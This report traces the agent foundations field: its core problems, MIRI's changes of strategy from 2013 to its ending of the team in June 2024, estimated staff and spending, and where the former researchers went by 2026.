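# How many people worked on agent foundations, and who paid for it, before and after MIRI's change of course

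## What agent foundations research is and when MIRI moved away from it

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what a rational agent is, how it decides, how it reasons about facts it has not had time to work out, and when it can rely on another agent or on a changed version of itself. Most people who call their work agent foundations do it to help with AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, named the subject and for about a decade employed most of the people who worked on it for that purpose. MIRI ended its agent foundations team in June 2024. Estimates of how much the subject shrank, and of how much funding it had received, depend on who counts as working on it and on which of MIRI's several changes of strategy one measures from.

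The research began before it was called agent foundations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research programme, and was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI announced the new title in July 2016 to distinguish the programme from a second one, on machine learning, that it planned to run in parallel. On its research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI said it was interested in settings where ordinary decision theory and probability theory often break down: where computation takes substantial resources, several agents interact, an agent reasons about itself, or an agent is not clearly separate from its surroundings. Researchers call the last of these embedded agency.

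### Three of its questions

Decision theory studies which action is best, and the answer becomes unclear when other agents can predict the choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself will defect if it holds the copy's move fixed and considers only what its own move would cause, since defecting gets it 1 more whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so each gets 1, when cooperating would have given each 2. Soares and Fallenstein used this game to argue that standard causal reasoning overlooks the logical link between the two choices. They also showed that this is hard to fix, because the opponent might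 run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the agent's move only 98 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, an agent that assumes a 98 per cent match whichever move it chooses will value cooperation at 1.96 and defection at 1.04. The open problem is whether the agent may assume this. Solving it would require a theory of what follows if a program produces an output that it does not in fact produce.

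Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that reasoning alone could settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer program that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. A person can know exactly what the program does and still not know the answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A mathematical truth is implied by every statement, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". A perfect Bayesian reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed treating probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability is the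 price at which it will buy or sell. The prices are reasonable, roughly, if no trader with a quickly computable strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits from them over time. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this condition. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm's price for "the nth digit is a 7" will be about ten cents for large n. The guarantees hold only in the long run and the algorithm wastes computing power, so the paper calls it "ultimately impractical".

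Tiling, which Abram Demski worked on at MIRI until the team ended, is the problem of trust in a successor. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes it as the question of when agents that can modify themselves will preserve desirable properties, or more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. A program might act only on what it can prove to be safe, and be able to build a cleverer successor with the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, since a successor whose actions it could all foresee would not be cleverer. Instead, it has to argue that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor acts only on proofs and the method of proof is sound. But the program cannot prove in general that its method of proof is sound. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this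 system proves X, then X is true" only where it can already prove X. A system that could prove this for every X could also prove falsehoods. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle and noted that much of it carries over to early attempts at replacing proof with probability. Demski extends the question to people, who also have to decide when they can justifiably trust an AI system they cannot predict in detail.

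### What separates it from other alignment research

In its guide to the field, MIRI told prospective researchers that agent foundations work looked much more like pure mathematics than like practical machine learning. Agent foundations researchers usually have no system to measure. Most empirical alignment research, by contrast, starts from a trained model. Researchers measure how the model behaves, change the training or the safeguards, and measure again.

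Soares and Fallenstein defended this with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a search algorithm to try to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have found that solution. Systems more capable than their designers would presumably find stranger ones, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and designers also want to know why the system should behave well. Soares and Fallenstein's model for that kind of knowledge was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate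 with shortcuts.

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense. He granted that logical induction was of no practical use to machine learning researchers, but said it was never meant to be. In his view, even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave an advanced system built on the same principles too opaque to align. A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that theorems about idealised agents will apply to trained systems. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, had doubts about the research even while it supported MIRI.

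Deciding who counts as an agent foundations researcher is harder than deciding which problems count as agent foundations, partly because of how MIRI itself used the term. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, the term at first covered everything in MIRI's agenda, including corrigibility (designing agents that accept correction) and value learning. Many people now use it mainly for decision theory, logical uncertainty and closely related topics.

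Several neighbouring lines of research are also theoretical, and people in the field disagree about whether they belong:

- Natural abstractions is the hypothesis that very different minds, given the same world, would settle on many of the same high-level concepts. Its questions resemble MIRI's, but its proponents also look for evidence in trained networks.
- Singular learning theory applies algebraic geometry to statistical learning. Alignment researchers use it to study how neural networks develop during training, so their mathematics is about trained models.
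- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, looks for formal explanations of why a particular neural network behaves as it does.
- Academic decision theory overlaps with MIRI's in content and differs in purpose. Philosophers argued about choices in the face of a predictor long before MIRI took up the subject, and most of them were not thinking about AI.

This report uses two headcounts because a single one would hide these disagreements. The narrow count covers people who do MIRI-style agent foundations research, whoever pays them. They study decision theory, logical uncertainty, embedded agency and self-trust in idealised agents for the sake of alignment. The wide count adds people who work on adjacent alignment theory, such as the first three items above, and academic decision theorists whose work is aimed at AI. For example, a mathematician who studies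 in the abstract how an agent could be indifferent to its own off switch belongs in the narrow count, while an engineer who trains a language model to accept correction is in neither.

Both counts are in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose combined hours equal one full-time job. A researcher-year, used to relate funding to numbers of people, is one researcher paid to work full time for one year.

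### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. By its own account, it spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities and fields of inquiry around existential risk and the study of clear thinking. In April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and prioritise what it then called Friendly AI math research (MIRI 2013). One reason was that mathematicians can take an interest in a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future. MIRI planned to test the idea cheaply, through workshops and visiting fellowships, and left open whether it would hire anyone. The effort began in 2013, but a full research team came later.

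Not everyone at MIRI worked on agent foundations, even once there was a team. MIRI assigned several researchers, including Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, to the machine learning agenda (MIRI 2016). In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI reported that it had cut back on that agenda because the problems had proved less tractable than its others. Issawiki dates the agenda's cancellation to the departure of Taylor and LaVictoire.

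A larger change came in 2017. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had come to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had assumed. They decided to explore new research directions, keep that work private at least through the end of the year, and hire engineers to build software for testing ideas about alignment, much of it in the programming language Haskell. A year later, Soares described the most ambitious hope as finding a new basis for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to the gradient descent that trains modern neural networks.

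MIRI continued to work on agent foundations during this period. In 2018, Soares called its problems "a major focus" and said that MIRI was studying them in parallel with the new directions. It is hard to tell who worked on which, partly because the two were closely related. Soares reported finding a solution to the original tiling problem while he was concentrating on the new research. MIRI had also adopted a policy of keeping most results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, so a list of publications will miss people.

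The engineering-heavy push lasted until 2020. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. This judgment did not apply to agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI singled out two pieces of agent foundations research as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework in which the same situation can be divided into agent and environment in different ways. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

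MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, while supporting both agent foundations and the 2017 research directions on a smaller scale. It turned towards policy and communications during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Harlan Stewart, of its communications team, said that the new top priority was broad public communication and policy change, and that MIRI was still supporting technical research. In June 2024, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month, because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

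### Two break points and three periods

"Before and after the pivot" can therefore refer to either of two dates. Agent foundations stopped being MIRI's main line of research in 2017, and MIRI stopped employing people to work on it in 2024. If a comparison uses only 2024, the "before" team had already worked alongside other priorities for seven years. Using only 2017 hides the loss of the subject's main employer within a long "after" period. The 2017 change is probably more important for funding, because it changed what a donation to MIRI paid for, while the 2024 change is more important for the number of people working on the subject.

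From here on, the periods are 2013–2016, 2017 to June 2024, and July 2024 onward. The middle period is the least uniform because it covers the engineering years, the search for a new plan and the first months of the policy work. It counts as one period because MIRI kept an agent foundations team throughout while its leaders put their main hopes elsewhere. The dates are fairly certain. MIRI wrote its summary of its own history in January 2024, but its announcements from 2013, 2017, 2018 and 2020 support it.

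Much of the money is harder to link to particular research because it came as general support, which an organisation may spend on anything, and the grant records do not show which research it paid for. Up to 2016, most of MIRI's research was agent foundations, so it is reasonable to guess that these grants paid for that work. From 2017, the same kind of grant could pay for a decision theorist or a Haskell programmer, and by 2023 it could also pay for someone writing to policymakers.

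## MIRI's research staff and budget, 2013 to 2024

Much of MIRI's income was general support, so the best way to divide it between agent foundations and other work is by the share of researchers who did each. MIRI had three researchers at the end of 2014 and about 19 at the end of 2019. Nearly all the growth after 2015 was in other research. The number of people working on agent foundations probably peaked at about six around the end of 2015, and was closer to four for most of the time after that.

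In the table, "stated" means MIRI published the figure, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence. Staff numbers are for the end of the year unless the cell gives another date. They exclude interns, administrators and research associates (who worked for MIRI from other institutions).

| Year | All research staff | On agent foundations | On other research | Agent foundations share | Spending |
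|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | unknown | at least 1, inferred | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2014 | 3, stated | 3, inferred | 0, inferred | 100%, inferred | $0.95M budget, stated |
| 2015 | 6, stated | 6, inferred | 0, inferred | 100%, inferred | $1.65M budget, stated |
| 2016 | 7 in September, stated | 3.5–4, inferred | 3–3.5, inferred | 50–57%, inferred | $1.73M, stated |
| 2017 | 11, inferred | 4–7, inferred | 4–7, inferred | 36–64%, inferred | just under $2.1M, stated |
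| 2018 | 14, inferred | 4–7, inferred | 7–10, inferred | 29–50%, inferred | just over $3.75M, stated |
| 2019 | 19, inferred | 4–8, inferred | 11–15, inferred | 21–42%, inferred | about $6M, stated |
| 2020 | 20 expected in February, stated | 4–8, inferred | 12–16, inferred | 20–40%, inferred | $7.7M, stated |
| 2021 | unknown | 4–7, inferred | unknown | unknown | $5.4M–$7.7M, stated |
| 2022 | unknown | 4–7, inferred | unknown | unknown | $5.4M, stated |
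| 2023 | unknown | 3–7, inferred | unknown | unknown | $5.4M–$7.7M, stated |
| 2024 | unknown | 3–7 until June, inferred; 0 from July, stated | unknown | unknown | $5.6M projected, stated |

### Up to 2016

At the start of 2015, MIRI had three researchers: Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Soares. It hired Patrick LaVictoire in March, Jessica Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December. Soares moved out of research to lead the organisation, which left six researchers.

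All six probably belong under agent foundations. In 2016, Open Philanthropy called it "the primary focus of MIRI's research so far". LaVictoire and Taylor later moved to the machine learning agenda, but in 2015 both worked on agent foundations problems. LaVictoire studied bargaining between agents that decide by proving theorems, and Taylor helped develop reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets agents reason about others as powerful as themselves. The count may be slightly high because the agenda then included value learning, but MIRI gave that a low priority in 2015.

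Year-end headcounts overstate how much research a growing team did. If the four recruits of 2015 each worked from the start of the month they joined, they worked a combined 20 months, or about 1.7 researcher-years. Adding Yudkowsky and Fallenstein for the full year and Soares for part of it brings the total to between 3.7 and 4.7 researcher-years, compared with a year-end headcount of six.

In September 2016, MIRI had seven technical research staff and planned to divide their time about equally between agent foundations and the new machine learning agenda (MIRI 2016). According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Taylor led the machine learning agenda, and Ryan Carey, a more junior researcher on a fixed term, supported her and built tools for a project with LaVictoire. That leaves Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Critch and Garrabrant for agent foundations, four of the seven, which is close to the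 planned split. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* also gives seven research fellows for the end of 2016, although this may repeat MIRI's figure.

The 50–57 per cent in the table applies only to the last months of 2016. If everyone worked on agent foundations until the end of August and the equal split began in September, the share for the whole year would be 83 per cent. Some machine learning work started earlier, so 80 per cent is a better figure for dividing that year's spending.

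### Growth from 2017 to 2019

MIRI still had seven research and assistant fellows in March 2017, and expected to reach ten within three or four months. The researchers on the machine learning agenda then left. Later that year, MIRI (2017) reported that it had fewer net additions than it had budgeted for because of high turnover. Its recruits in 2017 included three people who worked on agent foundations (Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) and its first two engineers under the new plan, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton.

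In December 2019, MIRI (2019) said that it had added eight research staff in two years, and that a ninth would bring the team to 20 in February 2020. That implies 11 at the end of 2017 and 19 at the end of 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists three new research staff for 2018, which implies 14 at the end of that year. These figures are right only if the increase of eight was net of departures. It probably was, since MIRI also said that the team had doubled, and 20 is nearly twice 11. One of the 20 was on a six-month trial.

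Few of these recruits were likely to work on agent foundations. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. A year later, MIRI (2018) said it was also hiring for agent foundations, "though at a much slower pace". It had found agent foundations researchers hard to recruit because it needed people with very similar judgment about which problems to pursue. It thought a good engineer could contribute to the newer work without such a close match.

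In 2016, MIRI aimed to eventually have 13 to 17 researchers and a budget of $3–4 million. It reached both numbers in 2018, but with a very different mix of people.

### What MIRI kept private

MIRI began withholding more of its results in early 2017, so its publications don't fully show who worked on what after that. Soares explained the reasons for this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in November 2018.

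One reason was that a theory of how to build systems that can be aligned might also help people build more capable ones. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest error a calculation could contain, but it doesn't make calculations faster. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell beforehand whether its own results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

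The other reasons were about how researchers work. Soares said that he and others at MIRI had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and that people reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that many outsiders wanted half-finished ideas.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, people elsewhere would have less to build on, and donors would have more trouble judging whether the work deserved support. He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because money had become less of a constraint.

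Because of the policy, publications understate how much agent foundations work was going on. MIRI rated its public progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizeable). For embedded world-models, the area that includes logical uncertainty, the rating fell from 5 in 2016 to 2 in 2017 and 1 in 2018. MIRI had just hired three researchers, even though the falling ratings might suggest that researchers had left the subject. MIRI warned against using the 2018 ratings to judge overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made his predictions.

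Publications also overstate the share of MIRI's research that was agent foundations, because MIRI released very little about its engineering work. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), part of a yearly series by the writer Larks, described MIRI as a group that "focuses on mathematics research". By then MIRI had been building up its engineering programme for almost two years.

### Working out the split for 2018

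MIRI continued to announce most of its new staff, so their names and backgrounds are better evidence than its papers. Of the 14 research staff at the end of 2018, four clearly worked on agent foundations, which gives the low figure. Garrabrant was the research lead for agent foundations, and he and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the field's open problems. Eisenstat solved a version of the tiling problem for agents with logical uncertainty. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen also worked on a Bayesian version of logical induction.

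Six others probably worked on something other than agent foundations. Liptrap and Tarleton had joined as engineers. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, joined in 2018. Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor joined the same year, while MIRI was recruiting engineers. Buck Shlegeris was a researcher who helped recruit for the new work.

Yudkowsky and Fallenstein are harder to classify. Both had worked on agent foundations for years, but they and Soares had also developed the ideas behind the new research directions, so the high figure counts half of Yudkowsky's time and half of Fallenstein's. It also includes the team's other two members, whose identities are uncertain. One may be Soares, who was doing research again, though MIRI may not have counted him at all.

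By this count, between four and seven people worked on agent foundations, or 29 to 50 per cent of the research staff. A reasonable best guess is five, or 36 per cent. MIRI did not describe what Weinstein-Raun and Payor worked on. If both did agent foundations, the high figure would be nine, but this is unlikely given whom MIRI was trying to hire.

Without the three recruits of 2018, the same reasoning gives four to seven people out of 11 for the end of 2017. The low figure for 2019 is still four, assuming none of them left. The recruits MIRI named that year included Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer, and Evan Hubinger, who planned to work on whether the goals a system acquires in training match the ones it was trained for. Neither belongs in the narrow count. The high figure rises from seven to eight because MIRI had not stopped hiring for agent foundations and did not name everyone it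 added.

These numbers exclude research associates and interns. In 2015, MIRI began paying its associates, who had mostly been unpaid collaborators. They included Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong, who were both still publishing on agent foundations problems as associates in 2018. MIRI also had nine research interns in 2018, who stayed about two and a half months on average and together supplied just under two researcher-years, though MIRI had particularly wanted interns with engineering skills.

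The total number of research staff after February 2020 is unknown. MIRI had expected to add about ten more people by the end of 2021, but it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. The agent foundations team seems to have avoided those cuts. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that the team's size "stayed the same" in 2021 and 2022 and that it had not tried to expand the team, but it did not give the number. The table carries the earlier estimate forward, excluding Yudkowsky's and Fallenstein's time, and lowers the minimum to three from 2023 onward because MIRI's closing announcement referred to "Scott Garrabrant and others".

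If the team stayed at four people while the research staff shrank, its share of the staff would have grown. Four people were 20 per cent of the 20 researchers MIRI expected in early 2020, and would have been 40 per cent if the staff had later fallen to ten. A share of 20 to 40 per cent is therefore a usable guess for 2021 and 2022, but much less reliable than the estimates for 2017 to 2019.

### Spending and reserves

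MIRI's spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019, while its research staff grew by about 70 per cent. Total spending per researcher, counting researchers at the end of each year, rose from about $190,000 in 2017 to $316,000 in 2019. These figures include administration, workshops and offices as well as salaries.

Part of the increase came from MIRI's decision to spend more after an unusually good year of fundraising. At the end of 2017, MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018, but it spent over $3.75 million. It raised the pay of existing staff who had been earning far below market rate, offered competitive salaries to experienced engineers, and ran eight workshops to interest computer scientists in AI risk. It also spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and equipping a larger office and about $170,000 on interns.

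At the end of 2024, MIRI reported that its annual expenses from 2019 to 2023 had ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. This is consistent with its earlier estimate of about $6 million for 2019. The 2020 figure exceeded the $6.4–7.4 million that MIRI had budgeted. For 2021 and 2023, the range shows only that expenses were between $5.4 million and $7.7 million.

Multiplying MIRI's spending in a given year by the share of its research staff working on agent foundations gives a rough estimate of what that research cost. For 2018, the estimate is $1.1 million to $1.9 million. The true figure was probably towards the lower end, because much of the extra spending that year went on recruiting engineers. The method is less reliable for 2023 and 2024, when MIRI was also building communications and policy teams, so even an exact share of research staff would assign too much of the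 budget to agent foundations.

MIRI usually kept enough in reserve for more than a year of work, and in November 2018 it had enough for about 18 months. At the end of 2024, it expected to have $16 million, enough for just over two years, though it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019. Its investments had risen that year, and it had spent less than it planned.

### The end of the team in June 2024

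In April 2024, MIRI still said it supported "various technical research programs" (MIRI, 2024), though the future of agent foundations was probably already under discussion. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that the process leading to the decision, and later his search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A count of researcher-years for 2024 should allow for this lost time.

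MIRI announced the decision on 14 June in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It said that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but had lost hope in its work as AI capabilities advanced and moved on to other priorities. The researchers would continue independently. MIRI also praised the team for "some stellar work over the years".

MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team but changing what it worked on, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with funding that could be spent only on its work. In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit receives and manages donations for a project that has no legal organisation of its own. MIRI already sponsored AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, in this way. MIRI rejected both options for agent foundations and said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

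Lack of money probably did not end the team. At the 2019 cost per researcher, four people would have cost about $1.3 million a year, or 8 per cent of the reserves MIRI expected to hold that December, and restricted donations would have covered part of that. The team seems to have depended on the confidence of its two sponsors, and it ended when they lost that confidence.

They were pessimistic partly because they thought time was short. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, was nine years away. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human cognition first, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter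 people.

At least one person at MIRI, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the wider change of course. In a footnote to the January update, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to do more technical work that would help regulators, and to draw on its agent foundations experience for theoretical frameworks. The team might have changed direction in this way, but MIRI did not say which changes it considered.

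Readers of the announcement on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, raised a different objection. One commenter could see why agent foundations no longer fitted an organisation that mainly campaigned for a pause in AI development. But a pause is useful because it gives people time to work, so the commenter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems that had to be solved in that time. Even if the plan was for cognitively enhanced people to finish the job, they would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. Another commenter added that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment.

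The reply came from someone at MIRI, almost certainly Rob Bensinger, since a later comment attributes its wording to "Rob". He said MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was good that the research existed. He said MIRI was open to projects that would be valuable with or without a pause, provided they were promising and either suited MIRI or were unlikely to happen elsewhere.

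This answers part of the objection, because a pause can create a need for alignment research without making agent foundations the research most worth doing. But Bensinger did not explain why MIRI would refuse to host a group that donors paid for and that he was glad to see continue. His last condition also seems to favour agent foundations, because MIRI had employed most of the people who worked on it. The disagreement is mainly about whether the research was promising, and neither the announcement nor the reply discussed its results in detail.

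Another commenter at first thought the decision was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. In the letter, the commenter argued that agent foundations might become critical if AI systems could soon help with research, and that people should have the groundwork ready for them. After talking to the team, the commenter decided not to publish it. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money and choose its own agenda, which seemed healthier to the commenter than staying with leaders who had little hope for the work. At that point the researchers had not yet settled on a leadership structure or a shared agenda, and the commenter was still trying to find them a fiscal sponsor.

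## Where former MIRI researchers went

Three of the five agent foundations researchers MIRI employed in the last years of its team are still doing the same kind of research. By early September 2026, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat were joining a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. It had taken about two years for a shared employer to appear, and Demski spent part of that time without pay. The other two researchers were Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Benya Fallenstein.

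### People who left earlier

Many other researchers left MIRI after 2015, and most of them had never worked on agent foundations. Besides the five above, at least 13 people were on MIRI's research staff at some point between 2015 and 2019 but were no longer on its *Team* page in spring 2026.

Three of the 13 had worked on agent foundations: Andrew Critch, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor. LaVictoire and Taylor left in 2017, about two years after they joined. Nine others probably did other work for their whole time at MIRI. Ryan Carey worked on the machine learning agenda, and the other eight joined during the engineering years: Jesse Liptrap, Nick Tarleton, Edward Kmett, Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor, Buck Shlegeris, Jeremy Schlatter and Evan Hubinger.

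The last of the 13 is Marcello Herreshoff, whom MIRI hired from Google in March 2017 together with Eisenstat. MIRI said only that the two would contribute to its work on AI alignment, so Herreshoff may or may not have worked on agent foundations. The share of earlier leavers who had done so is 31 per cent if he is counted among them and 23 per cent if he is not. He may also be one of the two unidentified researchers in the 2018 estimate, but the high figure in that estimate already allows for him.

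The destination figures below leave out all 13, whose later jobs remain unchecked, so they don't measure how many people left the field before 2024. Adding Critch, LaVictoire and Taylor to the five would make eight people, of whom between three and eight could still be working on agent foundations.

At least one former MIRI fellow outside these groups, Alex Altair, continued to work on agent foundations. He leads Dovetail, a small research group in the field. Vanessa Kosoy, who is not in the table because she was a research associate rather than a member of staff, also stayed close to the subject. In 2026 she was a mentor at a month-long seminar on the theory of alignment.

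### The researchers of MIRI's last years

MIRI never published a full list of the team it ended. Its announcement named only Garrabrant, and Demski wrote about his own departure. The other three names come from MIRI's *Our Team*, an undated staff page that is probably from around the beginning of 2024, since it lists Lisa Thiergart as research manager. The only full-time researchers on the page were these five and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, though MIRI warned that the list was not exhaustive. The five biographies all described agent foundations problems, but they were probably several years old, since Demski's said he was still finishing a doctorate.

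| Researcher | Joined MIRI | Left MIRI | First destination | Position in 2026 | Agent foundations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | June 2024 | independent research | Resolution | yes |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | June 2024 | independent research, at first unpaid | Resolution, previously AFFINE | yes |
| Sam Eisenstat | 2017 | 2026, inferred | Resolution | Resolution | yes |
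| Benya Fallenstein | 2014 | still listed in spring 2026 | none | MIRI | unclear |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | June 2017 | by spring 2026, inferred | unchecked | unchecked | unchecked |

MIRI had said that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024, but nearly two years later it still listed Eisenstat and Fallenstein under "Research". It seems more likely that they stayed on in some capacity than that the listing was out of date, because MIRI had updated the page in the meantime, adding its newer governance and communications staff and removing Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen.

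The figure of zero agent foundations researchers at MIRI from July 2024 is too low by up to two if Eisenstat or Fallenstein was still working on the subject there. MIRI did not say what either was working on. Eisenstat probably was still working on agent foundations, since his next job was in the field. Fallenstein's case is harder to judge because she had also helped develop MIRI's newer research directions.

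Sorted by type of employer, the five look like this:

| Destination | Late 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 2 (40%) | 0 |
| MIRI | 2 (40%), inferred | 1 (20%) |
| Another nonprofit | 0 | 3 (60%) |
| University | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI) | 0 | 0 |
| Outside alignment | 0 | 0 |
| Unchecked | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |

The share still working on agent foundations in 2026 is at least 60 per cent. It is 80 per cent if either Fallenstein or Benson-Tilsen is still doing so, and 100 per cent if both are. Excluding Fallenstein, because she apparently never left MIRI, would raise the minimum to 75 per cent.

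A high share is unsurprising for this group. These researchers had stayed with the subject for seven years after MIRI's leaders put their main hopes in other work, and less committed colleagues had plenty of time to leave. The share could be much lower among everyone who ever did agent foundations at MIRI.

### Demski's two years

Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. For the sake of his "sanity & happiness", he had mostly stopped worrying about money and gone back to research. A count of salaries would therefore miss him during these weeks, although he was working on the subject.

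The months before that were probably worse for his research, since the closure and his applications took up much of his time. If "much" means half to three quarters of the first six months of 2024, he lost about 0.25 to 0.4 researcher-years. Four people who each lost that much would together have lost 1 to 1.5 researcher-years before the team formally ended.

He had also set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pay a monthly subscription. He did not expect it to become his main income, but said he would prefer that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. Readers of the post thought he was asking for too little. The highest tier was initially $50 a month, and one reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters paying that much to make a salary. Another suggested a tier of $10,000 a month for anyone who wanted to fund a full-time researcher. One supporter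 promptly signed up for a new $500 tier.

Demski planned to continue with agent foundations, partly because several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him not to change subject. He would still work mainly on tiling, the problem of how an agent can trust its successor. He also wanted to keep clarifying basic concepts such as human values, and was interested in using AI to speed up safety research.

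Demski intended to work much more openly than he had at MIRI. Soares had argued in 2018 that researchers think more freely when they don't have to publish, but highly secretive work had left Demski feeling somewhat burned out. He thought secrecy slowed research down, because nobody outside could respond to it, and he found it hard to see how secret results would ever affect the world. MIRI had always assumed that "something would happen" if the team found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what that would be. He now planned to write more posts, perhaps publish academic papers, and open some of his research calls to the public. A rise in publications after 2024 could therefore come from the same few people publishing more of their work, rather than from an increase in the number of researchers.

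Money was still short that autumn. Demski agreed to lead a project on tiling at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, from January to April 2025. The project aimed to prove tiling theorems for agents that follow something like updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Demski told applicants he was not being paid for the work and directed anyone who wanted to help to his Patreon page.

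Demski later became a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, according to *Abram Demski*, MATS's profile of him for people applying to work with him. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Demski was still working on trust, starting with the simplest case, an agent that trusts itself. He had also begun a more speculative line of work, in which he guesses what practical advice the theory will eventually give and looks for machine learning experiments that could already use it.

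The profile also helps explain why the field grows slowly. Applicants had to be able to read and write proofs, and Demski said a person's fit was roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A good mathematician without philosophical skill might not see which theorems were worth proving. MIRI had reported a similar difficulty recruiting in 2018.

By September 2026, Demski was moving to Resolution with Garrabrant and Eisenstat.

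### AFFINE's attempt at a shared home

When MIRI announced the end of the team, supporters began looking for an organisation that could take in the researchers. One hoped for a team with its own leaders and a common agenda. Another thought pushing for a common agenda would be a mistake, and preferred an umbrella organisation that would handle administration while each researcher pursued what seemed most promising. The first largely agreed, and thought an umbrella organisation was the likely solution in the short term.

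AFFINE came out of these efforts. It applied on behalf of several former MIRI researchers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but received only relatively small amounts. One of the people involved wrote afterwards that the researchers still had no new institutional home and would probably have to keep applying for funding individually.

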